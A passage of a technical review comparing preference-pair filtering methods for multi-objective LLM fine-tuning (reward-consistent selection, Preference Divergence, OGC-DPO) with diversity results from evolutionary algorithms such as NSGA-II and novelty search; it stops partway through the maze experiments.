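Xu and colleagues justify the rule with an argument about MODPO, the version of DPO for several weighted criteria. Suppose that criterion 1 determines which response counts as chosen. Let m be the margin by which training already favours the chosen response, and let Δr₂ be that response's lead on criterion 2, which is negative if it trails. With weights w₁ and w₂, the loss for the pair is

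L = −log σ(m − (w₂/w₁)Δr₂).

The strength of each training step on the pair is proportional to

σ(−m + (w₂/w₁)Δr₂).

At the start of training, m is 0. With equal weights, the strength is 0.5 if the two responses tie on criterion 2, 0.88 if the chosen response leads by two points, and 0.12 if it trails by two. Criterion 2 therefore strengthens the push from criterion 1 when the two agree and weakens it when they conflict, which Xu and colleagues prove as a lemma. MODPO still trains toward the chosen response in a conflicting pair, but less strongly, whereas the filter drops the pair.

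Xu and colleagues state that the same logic covers three or more criteria, but it doesn't quite. With three, the strength is

σ(−m + (w₂Δr₂ + w₃Δr₃)/w₁).

If the weights are equal and the chosen response leads by three points on criterion 2 but trails by one on criterion 3, the strength is again 0.88, even though the pair is inconsistent. With more than two criteria, the argument supports keeping pairs in which the chosen response leads on the weighted sum of the other criteria, which is a scalar rule rather than a dominance rule.

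### Where the gain comes from

In their main test, Xu and colleagues tuned the SFT model for helpfulness and harmlessness at once. They report that RCS raised the average of the two rates by 23 points compared with training on the original pairs. They also tested a scalar method, which samples responses the same way as RCS but keeps the pair with the largest gap in the weighted sum, whether or not that pair is consistent.

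| Pairs used for DPO | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 46.7% | 50.0% | 48.4% |
| Original | 56.2% | 71.1% | 63.6% |
| Sampled, largest gap in weighted sum | 94.0% | 70.1% | 82.0% |
| Sampled, largest gap among consistent pairs | 96.3% | 77.0% | 86.7% |

The scalar method achieves 18.4 of the 23.1 points, so fresh responses with a wide gap in quality account for about four fifths of the gain. The consistency rule adds the remaining 4.6 points, mostly in helpfulness. In ParetoHqD's ablation, most of the improvement also came from something other than dominance. The consistency rule mattered more when Xu and colleagues tuned for harmlessness first and helpfulness second, where it beat the scalar method by 7.1 points on UltraFeedback and 5.4 on HelpSteer2.

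Another comparison, on HelpSteer2, shows that requiring consistency preserves harmlessness, the older criterion, while choosing pairs with a wide gap in helpfulness improves helpfulness, the newer one. Picking a consistent pair at random gave a harmless rate of 86.7% but a helpful win rate of only 55.0%. Picking the pair with the widest helpfulness gap, without requiring consistency, gave 70.0% and 69.6%. RCS, which does both, reached 84.2% and 62.9%.

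The rule can also be relaxed, either by requiring consistency on only some of the criteria or by mixing in some pairs that violate consistency slightly. When Xu and colleagues took the first approach, adding truthfulness as a third criterion and no longer requiring the chosen response to win on helpfulness, the harmless rate rose from 62.1% to 72.3% and the helpful win rate fell from 76.1% to 72.9%.

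| Inconsistent pairs added | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.4% | 71.1% | 77.8% |
| 5% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 77.4% |
| 10% | 82.1% | 73.0% | 77.6% |
| 20% | 75.0% | 74.3% | 74.6% |

Adding conflicting pairs, up to 10%, slightly lowers harmlessness, slightly raises helpfulness, and barely changes the average. Developers who want more variety could therefore keep some of these pairs without lowering the scores much. Xu and colleagues suggest that keeping such pairs selectively might make the data more diverse.

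Xu and colleagues measured the diversity of the training data, but not of the tuned models' outputs. They used self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and found 0.932 for the original pairs, 0.949 for RCS and 0.955 for the scalar method. Both sampled datasets are more repetitive than the original, but RCS, which applies the consistency rule, is slightly less repetitive than the scalar method, which does not. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra repetition comes from using sampled responses, which is plausible, since one model wrote them all. They could have tested this with pairs drawn at random from the same samples.

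### How quickly the filter runs out of pairs

The rule is easy to satisfy with two criteria and ten sampled responses per prompt. If the scores were independent, a prompt would yield no consistent pair only when one criterion ranked all ten responses in the reverse order of the other, which would happen about once in 10! (3.6 million) prompts.

If the criteria are independent, each one after the first halves the probability that one of two responses wins on all of them, because it has an even chance of favouring the same response as the first. With K criteria, that probability is 2¹⁻ᴷ.

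Overlap between the criteria slows the loss considerably. One way to model this is to draw K + 1 independent numbers and subtract one of them from each of the others. The K results represent the score gaps between two responses, and any two gaps have a correlation of 1/2. The gaps are all positive if the subtracted number is the smallest of the K + 1 and all negative if it is the largest, so one response wins on every criterion with probability 2/(K + 1).

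| Criteria | Pairs kept if independent | Expected number kept from 16 responses (120 pairs) | Pairs kept if gaps correlate at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60 | 67% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 15 | 40% |
| 8 | 0.8% | 0.9 | 22% |
| 15 | 0.006% | 0.007 | 12.5% |

The replication of RCS in *STAGE* started with 2.4 million possible pairs and kept fewer than 2,000, so at least nine in ten of its 20,000 prompts lost all their pairs. If its 15 criteria were independent, about 150 pairs would be expected to survive, compared with 300,000 if the correlation between criteria were 1/2. The actual number is much closer to the first figure, which is surprising because the 15 included closely related criteria such as reasoning quality and step-by-step explanation. The filter also accepted ties, which are common when scores are whole numbers from 1 to 5 and should have let more pairs through. *STAGE* does not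 report how much of the loss came from its additional sampling constraints.

To get back to 20,000 pairs, the replication dropped the strict filter and took every chosen response from a model with 235 billion parameters and every rejected response from one with 0.6 billion. This could also reduce diversity, because every chosen response now comes from a single model and training rewards whatever is distinctive about that model's style. This baseline scored below the method *STAGE* proposes, but the result does not test dominance filtering because the strict filter was not used.

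### Preference Divergence, a softer filter

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, avoid the shortage by ranking pairs by how far the criteria agree and keeping a fixed share, such as 30%. A preprint of the same work, *Beyond Single* (2025), reports the experiments in detail. The method assumes that each pair has a label from only one criterion, k, which determines the chosen response. The pair's Preference Divergence (PD) is the chosen response's total deficit on all the others:

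PD = −Σ [rⱼ(chosen) − rⱼ(rejected)], summed over all criteria j ≠ k.

A negative PD means the other criteria, taken together, also favour the chosen response. The formula for PD comes from rewriting DPO for an average of several rewards, and PD has the same role in the loss as the term for criterion 2 in MODPO. PD is therefore the scalar rule that the gradient argument supports when there are more than two criteria.

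Because the labels cover only one criterion per pair, the method estimates the other scores with a small reward model for each criterion, trained on 30% of the data. It then rescales the predicted gaps and clips them to between −1 and 1, so with four criteria, PD runs from −3 to 3. If the chosen response has gaps of 1, 1 and −0.3 on the other three criteria, its PD is −1.7. If it leads by 0.2 on all three, its PD is −0.6. A strict pair filter would keep only the consistent pair, while ranking by PD favours the conflicting one because its total lead is larger. If the criteria stood for groups of people, a strongly held majority preference could outweigh a minority's objection under PD.

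Zhang and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. For each prompt, they paired the response that had the highest average rating with another chosen at random, then labelled the pair using one of the four criteria, also chosen at random. They call a pair conflicting if this label contradicts the overall preference, and they built three datasets in which 30%, 20% and 10% of pairs conflict.

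They tuned a Llama-3.1-8B model on each selection with DPO. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2. Length control corrects for the judge's tendency to favour longer answers.

| Pairs used for DPO | 30% conflict | 20% conflict | 10% conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| All | 16.4 | 18.1 | 21.1 |
| Random 30% | 18.8 | 18.5 | 19.6 |
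| Most agreed-upon 30% | 24.7 | 25.2 | 26.1 |
| Most conflicting 30% | 12.5 | 12.6 | 12.3 |

Unlike ParetoHqD's ablation, this test includes a random subset of the same size, which separates the benefit of agreement from the effect of using less data. At 30% conflict, cutting the data at random gained 2.4 points over using all of it, and choosing the pairs by agreement gained another 5.9 points.

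Removing conflicts can't fully explain the lead over random selection, though, because the lead didn't shrink as conflicts became rarer. It was 5.9, 6.7 and 6.6 points as the conflict rate fell from 30% to 10%. In the dataset with 10% conflict, at most a third of the "most conflicting" pairs can contradict the overall preference, yet training on them still made the model worse. PD also measures how far apart the two responses are. It is lowest for pairs in which one response is much better than the other, and such pairs may be easier to learn from. The results for RCS suggest the same.

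An agreement filter can also pick up a bias that all its reward models share. Zhang and colleagues correct their reward models for favouring long responses. When they tested the filter without this correction at 30% conflict, the tuned model's answers became 11% longer and its win rate fell from 24.7 to 22.1. If every reward model favoured formal prose, the criteria would appear to agree on formal responses, and the filter would select for them. Zhang and colleagues tracked no feature of style except length, and they did not measure output diversity.

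### Leaving out conflicts at equal budget

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion about conflicting pairs. Its method, OGC-DPO, is designed for developers who pay for each label. Each label compares one pair on one criterion, and the method buys the labels that should change the model most in directions that earlier labels for that criterion have not covered. Each label trains the model only on its own criterion, and the method then combines the gradients from the different criteria into one update.

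In each of six rounds, the model wrote three responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the method obtained 300 labels from reward models. Vu and colleagues then repeated the experiment without the conflicting pairs, using the same number of labels on the rest. They tested three models of 3 to 9 billion parameters on three datasets, which have two, four and five criteria. Excluding conflicting pairs lowered the average reward in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The reward fell most for two of the models on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the criteria are helpfulness and harmlessness, and fell less on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer.

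If the combinations were independent and excluding conflicts made no difference, the chance of nine losses out of nine would be 1 in 512. But the combinations share reward models and datasets, so they aren't fully independent. The same reward models also supplied the labels and scored the results, so the losses are evidence about those scores more than about what people prefer.

Vu and colleagues explain the result with a short inequality. For two responses A and B, let q be the model's current preference for A, defined as

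q = σ(β × change in log(P(A)/P(B)) since the start of tuning),

so that q = 0.5 means tuning has not changed the odds. Let pₖ be the probability that a label on criterion k favours A. The expected DPO gradient from such a label is (q − pₖ)h, where h is a direction that depends on the pair but not on the criterion. A label therefore has no expected effect when q equals pₖ.

Now suppose the criteria conflict, with p₁ at least 1/2 + δ and p₂ at most 1/2 − δ for some positive δ. Whatever the value of q,

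|q − p₁| + |q − p₂| ≥ p₁ − p₂ ≥ 2δ,

so at least one of the two distances is δ or more. If p₁ is 0.8 and p₂ is 0.2, for example, the model's preference always differs from at least one of them by 0.3 or more. The model cannot satisfy both criteria, so a label on at least one of them always carries a training signal. If both probabilities are 0.8, the signal disappears once q reaches 0.8.

The guarantee depends on the gap between p₁ and p₂, and criteria can produce a gap without conflicting. Two criteria that both favour A, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, guarantee a distance of at least 0.2, whereas two that barely conflict, at 0.55 and 0.45, guarantee only 0.05. Vu and colleagues therefore distinguish informative conflicts from uninformative ones, but a pair filter discards both. One example of an uninformative conflict is a pair of nearly identical refusals that the reward models happen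 to rank in opposite orders.

The criteria conflicted in 50% to 60% of the pairs OGC-DPO chose from PKU-SafeRLHF, 29% to 44% from UltraFeedback and 58% to 80% from HelpSteer. If the criteria were independent, they would conflict in 50%, 87.5% and 94% of pairs, respectively. The criteria in UltraFeedback evidently overlap a great deal, so a strict filter would keep far more pairs there than the one in eight expected if they were independent.

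### Why the findings differ

The two experiments label conflicting pairs differently. Zhang and colleagues give each pair one label from a randomly chosen criterion, and DPO uses it as an overall preference between the two responses. Because every pair includes the response with the highest average rating, a label that favours the other response trains the model toward the one that is worse on average. Such a label is wrong as a measure of overall quality, which is what the benchmark tests. OGC-DPO uses a harmlessness label only as evidence about harmlessness, and Vu and colleagues measure success by the average reward across criteria. A label that improves one criterion can therefore raise the score even if it conflicts with another criterion.

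Keeping track of the criterion does not help by itself, however. If one criterion is picked at random for each pair, the expected gradient is (q − p̄)h, where p̄ is the average of the pₖ. Collecting a label for every criterion and averaging the gradients gives the same expected gradient, with less noise per pair. The benefit of OGC-DPO must come from choosing labels that the model doesn't already satisfy and balancing the gradients from different criteria. Zhang and colleagues' random labels had neither advantage.

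The results for RCS also complicate the explanation. Xu and colleagues tested their pairs with SPO, a sequential relative of MODPO that accounts for earlier criteria in its loss. SPO averaged 64.4% on the original UltraFeedback pairs, the same as plain DPO. It reached 70.4% on pairs from the scalar method and 78.6% on reward-consistent pairs. A loss that accounts for several criteria didn't make conflicting pairs harmless in this case. A study would have to train with and without conflicting pairs, and with and without separate treatment of each criterion, on the same data to settle the question.

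### What conflicting pairs do for diversity

Higher reward does not imply greater diversity. If a model gives response i with probability pᵢ, and that response has reward rᵢ, the model's average reward is Σ pᵢrᵢ. This is highest when the model always gives the top-scoring response. If two responses have the same reward, the average is the same whether the model alternates between them or uses only one. The drop in reward when Vu and colleagues excluded conflicting pairs therefore doesn't show that those pairs make outputs more varied.

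The equation for the gradient gives a better reason to think they might. Suppose that helpfulness favours A with probability 0.9 and harmlessness favours B with the same probability. If training weights the two equally, their expected gradients cancel at q = 0.5, where the odds of A over B are the same as before tuning. If both criteria favour A with probability 0.9, the expected gradients reach zero only at q = 0.9. At β = 0.1, which Xu and colleagues and Vu and colleagues both used, reaching that point would multiply the odds of A over B by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. Training stops long before then, but until it does, the expected gradient keeps raising the odds of A.

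A pair filter removes conflicting pairs, which hold the odds between two responses steady, and keeps consistent pairs, which push the odds toward the preferred response. These effects hold in expectation even when each pair has only one label from a random criterion, so keeping conflicting pairs could preserve variety in Zhang and colleagues' setting while lowering the win rate. The effect on variety depends on which responses the pairs contain, since holding the odds steady between two nearly identical refusals preserves no useful variety.

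A conflict from Vu and colleagues does involve a meaningful difference. Both responses decline to help with a phishing website, but the first offers guidance on collecting data legitimately and the second warns of legal consequences. The first scores 16.9 points higher on helpfulness and 6.2 points lower on harmlessness. In a similar example from Xu and colleagues, a curt "no" to a question about siblings marrying gets the highest harmlessness score, while a fuller explanation is more helpful. A strict filter would discard both pairs. If a flat refusal usually gets the top harmlessness score, a fuller reply can rarely dominate it, and the filtered data will rarely train the model to avoid it.

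The filter could also make the chosen responses more alike. Xu and colleagues illustrate RCS with a question about getting the most out of a GPT model. The original chosen response contains only practical tips, while the new one also includes a reminder to respect ethical guidelines. If winning on harmlessness often requires such a reminder, many chosen responses will contain one, and the model will learn to add it to ordinary answers.

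However, a filtered model could end up more varied than an unfiltered one simply because it has trained less. Zhang and colleagues train for one pass over the pairs they keep, so keeping 30% of the pairs means 70% fewer updates and less opportunity for the model to drift from its starting point. RCS doesn't shorten training in this way, because it replaces the pairs it rejects and keeps the dataset at about its original size.

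## Elitist selection in evolutionary algorithms: NSGA-II

None of the alignment studies that filter by dominance measured how much a tuned model's answers vary. Researchers on evolutionary algorithms have selected by dominance since the early 1990s, and they have both measured and proved how this affects the variety of the surviving candidates. Selection by dominance generally preserves differences that affect the scores but easily loses others.

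An evolutionary algorithm searches for good solutions to a problem by keeping a set of candidates, called the population, and changing it over many rounds, called generations. A candidate might be a bridge design or, in most of the mathematical work, a string of bits. *A Tutorial on Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, by Zitzler, Laumanns and Bleuler, describes how each round works. The algorithm selects promising candidates as parents, then produces offspring by combining parents (recombination, or crossover) and making small random changes (mutation). Finally, it selects which candidates will form the next generation. This last step is the most similar to a data filter. An algorithm is elitist if the best candidates found so far always survive this final selection.

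### How NSGA-II selects

*A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm* (Deb, Pratap and colleagues, 2002) introduced NSGA-II, short for non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm II. Like its predecessor, NSGA-II sorts candidates by dominance, but it is also elitist and does not require users to specify how close two candidates can be before they count as similar.

Each generation starts with N parents and N offspring. NSGA-II merges them into one pool of 2N, so a good parent can survive even if all its offspring are worse. It then sorts the pool into successive Pareto fronts, just as ParetoHqD does with training examples. The first front enters the next generation, then the second, and so on until a front is too large for the remaining places. From that front, NSGA-II takes the candidates with the largest crowding distance, a measure of how isolated each one is from the rest of its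 front.

To calculate crowding distance, the algorithm sorts the front separately on each criterion m. Candidate i then has one neighbour just above it and one just below it on that criterion, and its crowding distance is

dᵢ = Σₘ [fₘ(neighbour above) − fₘ(neighbour below)] / (highest fₘ − lowest fₘ),

where fₘ is the score on criterion m and the highest and lowest scores are those within the front. Candidates at either end of a sorted list get an infinite distance.

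Suppose the eight responses from the earlier example are the merged pool. If N is 4, the first front (A, B, C and D) exactly fills the next generation. If N is 3, NSGA-II must drop one of the four.

| Response | Scores (helpful, harmless) | Helpfulness term | Harmlessness term | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (9, 2) | – | – | ∞ |
| B | (8, 4) | (9 − 7)/5 = 0.40 | (6 − 2)/7 = 0.57 | 0.97 |
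| C | (7, 6) | (8 − 4)/5 = 0.80 | (9 − 4)/7 = 0.71 | 1.51 |
| D | (4, 9) | – | – | ∞ |

NSGA-II drops B, which has the closest neighbours. If N is 5, it keeps all four and adds either E, which is plain, or H, which is in dialect. These two make up the second front, so both are endpoints with infinite crowding distance. The algorithm breaks the tie at random, regardless of the responses' style.

### The evidence on elitism

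Without elitism, an algorithm can lose a good candidate by chance. In *Comparison of multiobjective evolutionary algorithms*, Zitzler, Deb and Thiele (2000) tested a range of methods on six functions, each with a feature that makes the search difficult, such as many local optima. They concluded that elitism was important for improving the search. Deb and colleagues then found that NSGA-II usually got closer to the true front and spread its solutions more widely than two rival algorithms. Both rivals were also elitist, so this comparison is better evidence for the rest of NSGA-II's design than for elitism.

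The benefit of elitism depends on the strength of mutation and on how the algorithm treats crowded candidates. Suppose a non-elitist algorithm chooses each parent by drawing k candidates at random and taking the best. When a population of N produces N offspring, the best candidate is the parent of about k of them. If mutation flips χ bits per offspring on average, roughly a fraction e^−χ of the offspring are exact copies of their parent. The best candidate therefore tends to persist only if k·e^−χ > 1, or χ < ln k. For k = 2, the limit is 0.69 flipped bits per offspring.

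*Non-Elitist Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2023) sets the mutation rate at 95% of this limit, because a non-elitist population may not converge if the rate is too high. An elitist algorithm can use a higher rate, since the parent survives even if every offspring is worse.

Later experiments suggest that elitism is not always best. In *Non-elitist Evolutionary Multi-objective Optimizers Revisited*, Tanabe (2020) compared two elitist selection rules with a non-elitist one on problems with two criteria. The non-elitist rule did very well on problems with many variables, provided that it used particular crossover methods and that a separate archive of unlimited size stored the good solutions. The archive keeps these solutions available to the user even if the population loses them.

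*Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) reports that mathematical work had produced little convincing evidence that non-elitism is useful. When selection is too weak, non-elitist algorithms lose good solutions so often that they can take exponentially long to find the best one.

### Losing points on the front

NSGA-II can still lose good candidates when the best front is too large for the population. Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, studied this on a simple problem called OneMinMax. Each candidate is a string of n bits, and the two criteria are its number of zeros and number of ones. Any gain on one criterion is an equal loss on the other, so no string dominates another. The front has n + 1 points, from all zeros to all ones.

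Zheng and Doerr proved that a population of at least 4(n + 1) keeps every point on the front that it finds, and finds them all in an expected O(n log n) generations. A population of exactly n + 1 has just enough room for one candidate at each point. If each parent in it produces one offspring by flipping a single random bit, then with probability approaching 1 as n grows, the population misses at least a fixed share of the front in every generation for an exponentially long time.

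Suppose the population has one candidate at nearly every point. Once offspring are added, about two thirds of the points have exactly two candidates each, and these candidates all tie on crowding distance. NSGA-II must discard half the pool. Even if it discards all the other candidates first, it must still remove a quarter of the tied ones at random. A point with two candidates then loses both with probability about 1/16, so at least about 4% of the front is lost in one generation.

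In experiments with strings of up to 400 bits, populations of this size missed about 20% of the front. They missed about 40% on a second problem, where many strings are dominated. The two ends of the front always survive once the algorithm has found them, so the losses fall in the middle, which the remaining candidates cover quite evenly. A population twice the size of the front was enough in practice on both problems. Zheng and Doerr also describe later work that greatly reduces the losses by discarding candidates one at a time and recalculating the crowding distances after each removal.

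### Losing one of two equal peaks

TwoMax is a problem with one criterion. It scores a string of bits by its number of ones or its number of zeros, whichever is larger, so the all-ones and all-zeros strings both get the top score. Friedrich, Oliveto and colleagues used a problem of this kind in *Theoretical analysis of diversity mechanisms for global exploration* to test whether an elitist algorithm can find both of the best solutions. The algorithm produces one offspring at a time, usually by flipping each bit with probability 1/n, where n is the length of the string, and then discards the worst candidate.

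A random starting population usually has some strings with more ones and some with more zeros. If the strings on one side become fitter, their offspring displace those on the other. *Runtime Analysis of Probabilistic Crowding and Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2018) summarises the result that, with high probability, one side dies out and the whole population converges to a single peak. The proof applies to populations that are small compared with the string length n. Once every candidate is at one peak, the algorithm can reach the other only by flipping all n bits at once, which has probability n⁻ⁿ. For strings of 30 bits, that is about one in 2 × 10⁴⁴.

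Friedrich and colleagues also tested ways to preserve diversity, and some failed. Rejecting exact duplicates doesn't keep solutions on the second peak, because strings that differ by one bit can still take over the population. For the same reason, removing duplicate examples from a fine-tuning dataset would not protect a rare style from a filter that favours a common one.

Deterministic crowding works much better because each offspring competes only with its own parent, so every line of descent climbs the peak on its own side. The algorithm misses a peak only if all μ starting candidates are on the same side, which has a probability of 2 × (1/2)^μ, or one in 512 for ten candidates. *Runtime Analysis of Restricted Tournament Selection for Bimodal Optimisation* (2022) gives the same bound. A data filter that computes a separate front within each cluster of similar examples would limit competition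 similarly.

Fitness sharing instead lowers a candidate's score if other candidates are close to it. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2018), a survey of mathematical results, reports that the usual version finds both peaks efficiently with three or more candidates but often fails with two.

TwoMax is better evidence about selection by a single score than about dominance. OneMinMax uses the same strings and the same two counts, but treats the counts as separate criteria. The all-ones and all-zeros strings are the two ends of its front, and NSGA-II never loses them after finding them. A dominance filter would likewise keep two very different kinds of response if each were best on a different criterion. The danger shown by TwoMax remains for kinds of response that no criterion distinguishes, such as a formal answer and a dialect answer that are equally helpful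 and equally harmless.

### Different solutions with equal scores

Even when NSGA-II covers the whole front, it may keep only a few of the solutions that reach each point. In OneMinMax with four bits, 1100 and 0011 differ in every position but have the same scores, as do the four other strings with two zeros and two ones. With 100 bits, about 10²⁹ strings share the middle point of the front, and any one of them covers it.

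Crowding distance works against different solutions with identical scores. Zheng and Doerr show that, with two criteria, at most four candidates with identical scores can have a distance above zero. These are the first and last of the group in each of the two sorted lists. Every other member has neighbours with the same scores, so its distance is zero. If a hundred different responses all scored 7 for helpfulness and 6 for harmlessness, NSGA-II would discard at least 96 of them first when space ran out, however different their texts were.

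Suppose the pool of eight gains a ninth response, C′, which is in dialect and has the same scores as C. Neither dominates the other, so C′ joins C on the first front. NSGA-II has room for only four responses, so it drops one of the pair, and which one it drops depends only on how the sorting procedure orders ties.

With room for three responses, NSGA-II can drop both C and C′. If C comes just below C′ in both sorted lists, the crowding distances are 0.97 for B, 0.89 for C and 0.63 for C′, so A, B and D survive. Without C′, C would have had a distance of 1.51 and B would have been dropped instead. Adding a response in a minority style therefore removes both responses that offered the balanced trade-off. Recalculating the distances after each removal keeps C, because its distance rises back to 1.51 once C′ is gone, but the dialect response is still lost.

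Other algorithms share this weakness. Zitzler, Laumanns and Bleuler note that most methods measure only the distance between solutions' scores, rather than between the solutions themselves. SPEA, one of the algorithms they describe, deletes any solution from its archive whose scores duplicate another's. Applied to text, this rule would treat C and C′ as copies.

Multimodal multi-objective optimisation covers problems in which different solutions have equal scores and the user wants to keep several of them. An engineer might want two bridge designs of equal cost and strength in case one proves hard to build. The Omni-optimizer, an extension of NSGA-II by Kalyanmoy Deb and Santosh Tiwari, calculates one crowding distance from the scores and another from the solutions' own variables. A solution that is unusually isolated on either measure gets the larger of the two distances, so it can survive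 because its variables differ from those of other solutions with the same scores.

A data filter could do the same with embeddings instead of the variables, but the embeddings would have to reflect style. The general-purpose model that Yang tested would still give C and C′ almost identical embeddings.

### When dominance stops discriminating

The first front grows with the number of criteria, so NSGA-II relies more on crowding distance when there are many criteria. The table shows the expected size of the first front in a merged pool of 200 solutions, from which NSGA-II selects 100, assuming the criteria are independent and never tie.

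| Criteria | Expected size of the first front |
|---|---|
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 67 |
| 7 | 126 |
| 10 | 180 |

With two criteria, NSGA-II goes through many fronts before it fills 100 places, so dominance determines nearly all of the selection. With seven criteria, the first front alone usually contains more than 100 candidates. With ten, dominance rules out only about 20 candidates, and crowding distance removes the other 80.

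Crowding distance also becomes less reliable with more than two criteria. On a front with two criteria, sorting candidates by one puts them in reverse order on the other, so each candidate has the same neighbours in both lists. With three criteria, neighbours on one can be far apart on the other two, as with candidates scoring (5, 9, 1) and (5, 1, 9), so the formula can treat a candidate as crowded when no other is close to it. Zheng and Doerr report a later proof that NSGA-II cannot find the full front of OneMinMax in polynomial time with three or more criteria, and that it has difficulty even approximating it. They add that NSGA-III, a successor that uses fixed reference points instead of crowding distance, avoids these problems with three criteria.

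A front filter with many criteria and a fixed budget also needs some other way to choose among the examples on its front. Chen, Ishibuchi and Shang (2021), in *Clustering-Based Subset Selection in Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization*, study this choice separately. They start with as many as 10,000 points that all lie on a front and select 100 of them in a single step, which makes their task closer to data filtering than the usual cycle of selection and breeding. The aim is to choose a subset S that minimises

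(1/n) Σⱼ min ‖xⱼ − s‖, with the minimum taken over all s in S.

This is the average distance from each of the n points to the nearest selected one. Chen and colleagues show that minimising it is equivalent to a standard form of clustering, which divides the points into groups and keeps the most central point of each. They compared six methods, and the ranking depended on the size of the pool. With three criteria, K-means++ was the worst at choosing 100 points from 200 but the best at choosing 100 from 10,000.

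In the experiments, each x is a vector of scores, so the selected points cover the available trade-offs. The same formula would work if x were the embedding of a response. A filter could first use dominance to exclude weak examples, then use this method to keep a wide range of the remaining texts.

### Saving places for dominated candidates

Making selection less strict can also preserve variety. *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (2024) finds that algorithms that sort the whole population into fronts have an advantage over simple ones that discard every dominated solution. It presents this as a reason to keep some dominated solutions.

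Controlled elitism reserves places for lower fronts, with fewer places for each successive front. With the original eight responses and four places, it might take two from the first front, one from the second and one from the third. Crowding distance would choose A and D from the first front, the second would supply E or H, and the third would supply F, its only member. Either way, the selection would include dialect, whereas the ordinary front filter keeps four formal responses. The average sum of the two scores would fall modestly, from 12.25 to 11.5 or 11.75.

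Adding random candidates can also help preserve diversity. Zanjani Miyandoab, Rahnamayan and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Diversity in Multi-objective Feature Selection*, used NSGA-II to choose which features a classifier should use, judging each candidate set by its classification error and the share of features kept. They observed that the initial candidates were similar and that the average distance between candidates fell quickly. Their modified version starts with a more varied population and replaces the last front with random candidates in every generation, unless all the candidates are on one front.

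On training data from 12 datasets, the modified version averaged a hypervolume of 0.97 out of a possible 1, while the ordinary version stayed below 0.67 on every dataset. Some of this improvement came from the new starting population, which had a much higher hypervolume before any selection. Zanjani Miyandoab and colleagues attribute the lack of variety mainly to crossover and mutation, which produce candidates close to their parents. Their experiment therefore shows that variety can improve a search, but it doesn't measure how much variety dominance removes.

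### How far the analogy goes

The results about a single round of selection apply most directly to data filters. Crowding distance depends only on the scores, so a set of training examples has the same crowding distances as a set of bit strings with the same scores. The results about long searches are harder to apply, because an evolutionary algorithm selects repeatedly and breeds each generation from the survivors of the last.

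Repeated selection reduces variety even when it is neutral. If each generation consists of N random copies of candidates from the previous one, and c is the population's collision probability, the expected value of 1 − c is multiplied by 1 − 1/N each generation. With 100 candidates, one round removes an expected 1% of this diversity and 300 rounds remove 95%. A TwoMax peak also takes many rounds to go extinct, so a single pass through a data filter is unlikely to eliminate a common style that scores as well as the others. Repeatedly filtering a model's outputs and training on them would be a closer parallel.

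However, a single pass through a data filter can discard a much larger share of its pool than one generation of NSGA-II. NSGA-II discards half of its pool each generation. ParetoHqD cuts 160,000 examples to 100 for each model, which is a larger reduction than ten successive halvings.

Evolutionary algorithms can also recover some of what they lose. On OneMinMax, a population that is too small keeps losing points on the front and rediscovering others through mutation. A data filter has no mutation, so it cannot recreate a response it has discarded. But the model's original training usually included many styles, so the model can retain a style that is missing from the filtered data.

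Evolutionary algorithms and fine-tuning differ most in how they use the survivors. In an evolutionary algorithm, the final population is the result, so any solution missing from it is lost. In fine-tuning, the surviving examples are training data, and the model generalises from them to prompts they don't cover. A model tuned on formal answers might still reply in dialect to a user who writes in dialect, or it might use the formal tone for every subject. Evolutionary algorithms offer no evidence on which is more likely, because they have no step in which a model learns from the survivors.

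## Searching for variety as well as quality: novelty search and MAP-Elites

NSGA-II spreads its survivors across the range of scores, but it can lose differences between candidates that don't affect the scores. Other evolutionary algorithms measure what candidates do and select for variety in that behaviour. Experiments with these algorithms show that variety can help even when the goal is a single good solution, but how much it helps depends heavily on the kind of variety preserved.

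### Deception

To escape a Chinese finger trap, you have to push your fingers together first, which seems to make things worse, before you can pull them out. An algorithm that scored each attempt by the distance between the fingers would reject that necessary first step. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the solution. The intermediate steps that do lead there, which they call stepping stones, may score badly.

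Deception is a danger mainly when developers repeatedly filter a model's outputs and train on those that pass, because a single filtering pass has no later steps for it to affect.

### The maze experiments

Lehman and Stanley tested deception with a simulated robot that had to reach a goal in a maze within a fixed time. A small neural network steered the robot, using sensors for nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The NEAT algorithm evolved these networks, starting with simple ones and gradually adding connections. The usual score is how close the robot ends up to the goal, which rewards robots that drive into dead ends near it.

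Novelty search ignores the goal and rewards a robot for ending where few others have ended. The novelty of a robot x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ), summed over the k nearest neighbours μᵢ.

In the maze, dist is the squared distance between two robots' final positions. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 2 units from its two nearest neighbours has a novelty of 2.5, while one that stops 10 units from both has a novelty of 100. The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of past robots whose novelty exceeded a threshold when they first appeared. Without the archive, the population could drift back to places it had already explored.

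Lehman and Stanley ran each method 40 times on two mazes, with up to 250,000 robots per run. They also included a version that selected robots at random.

| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

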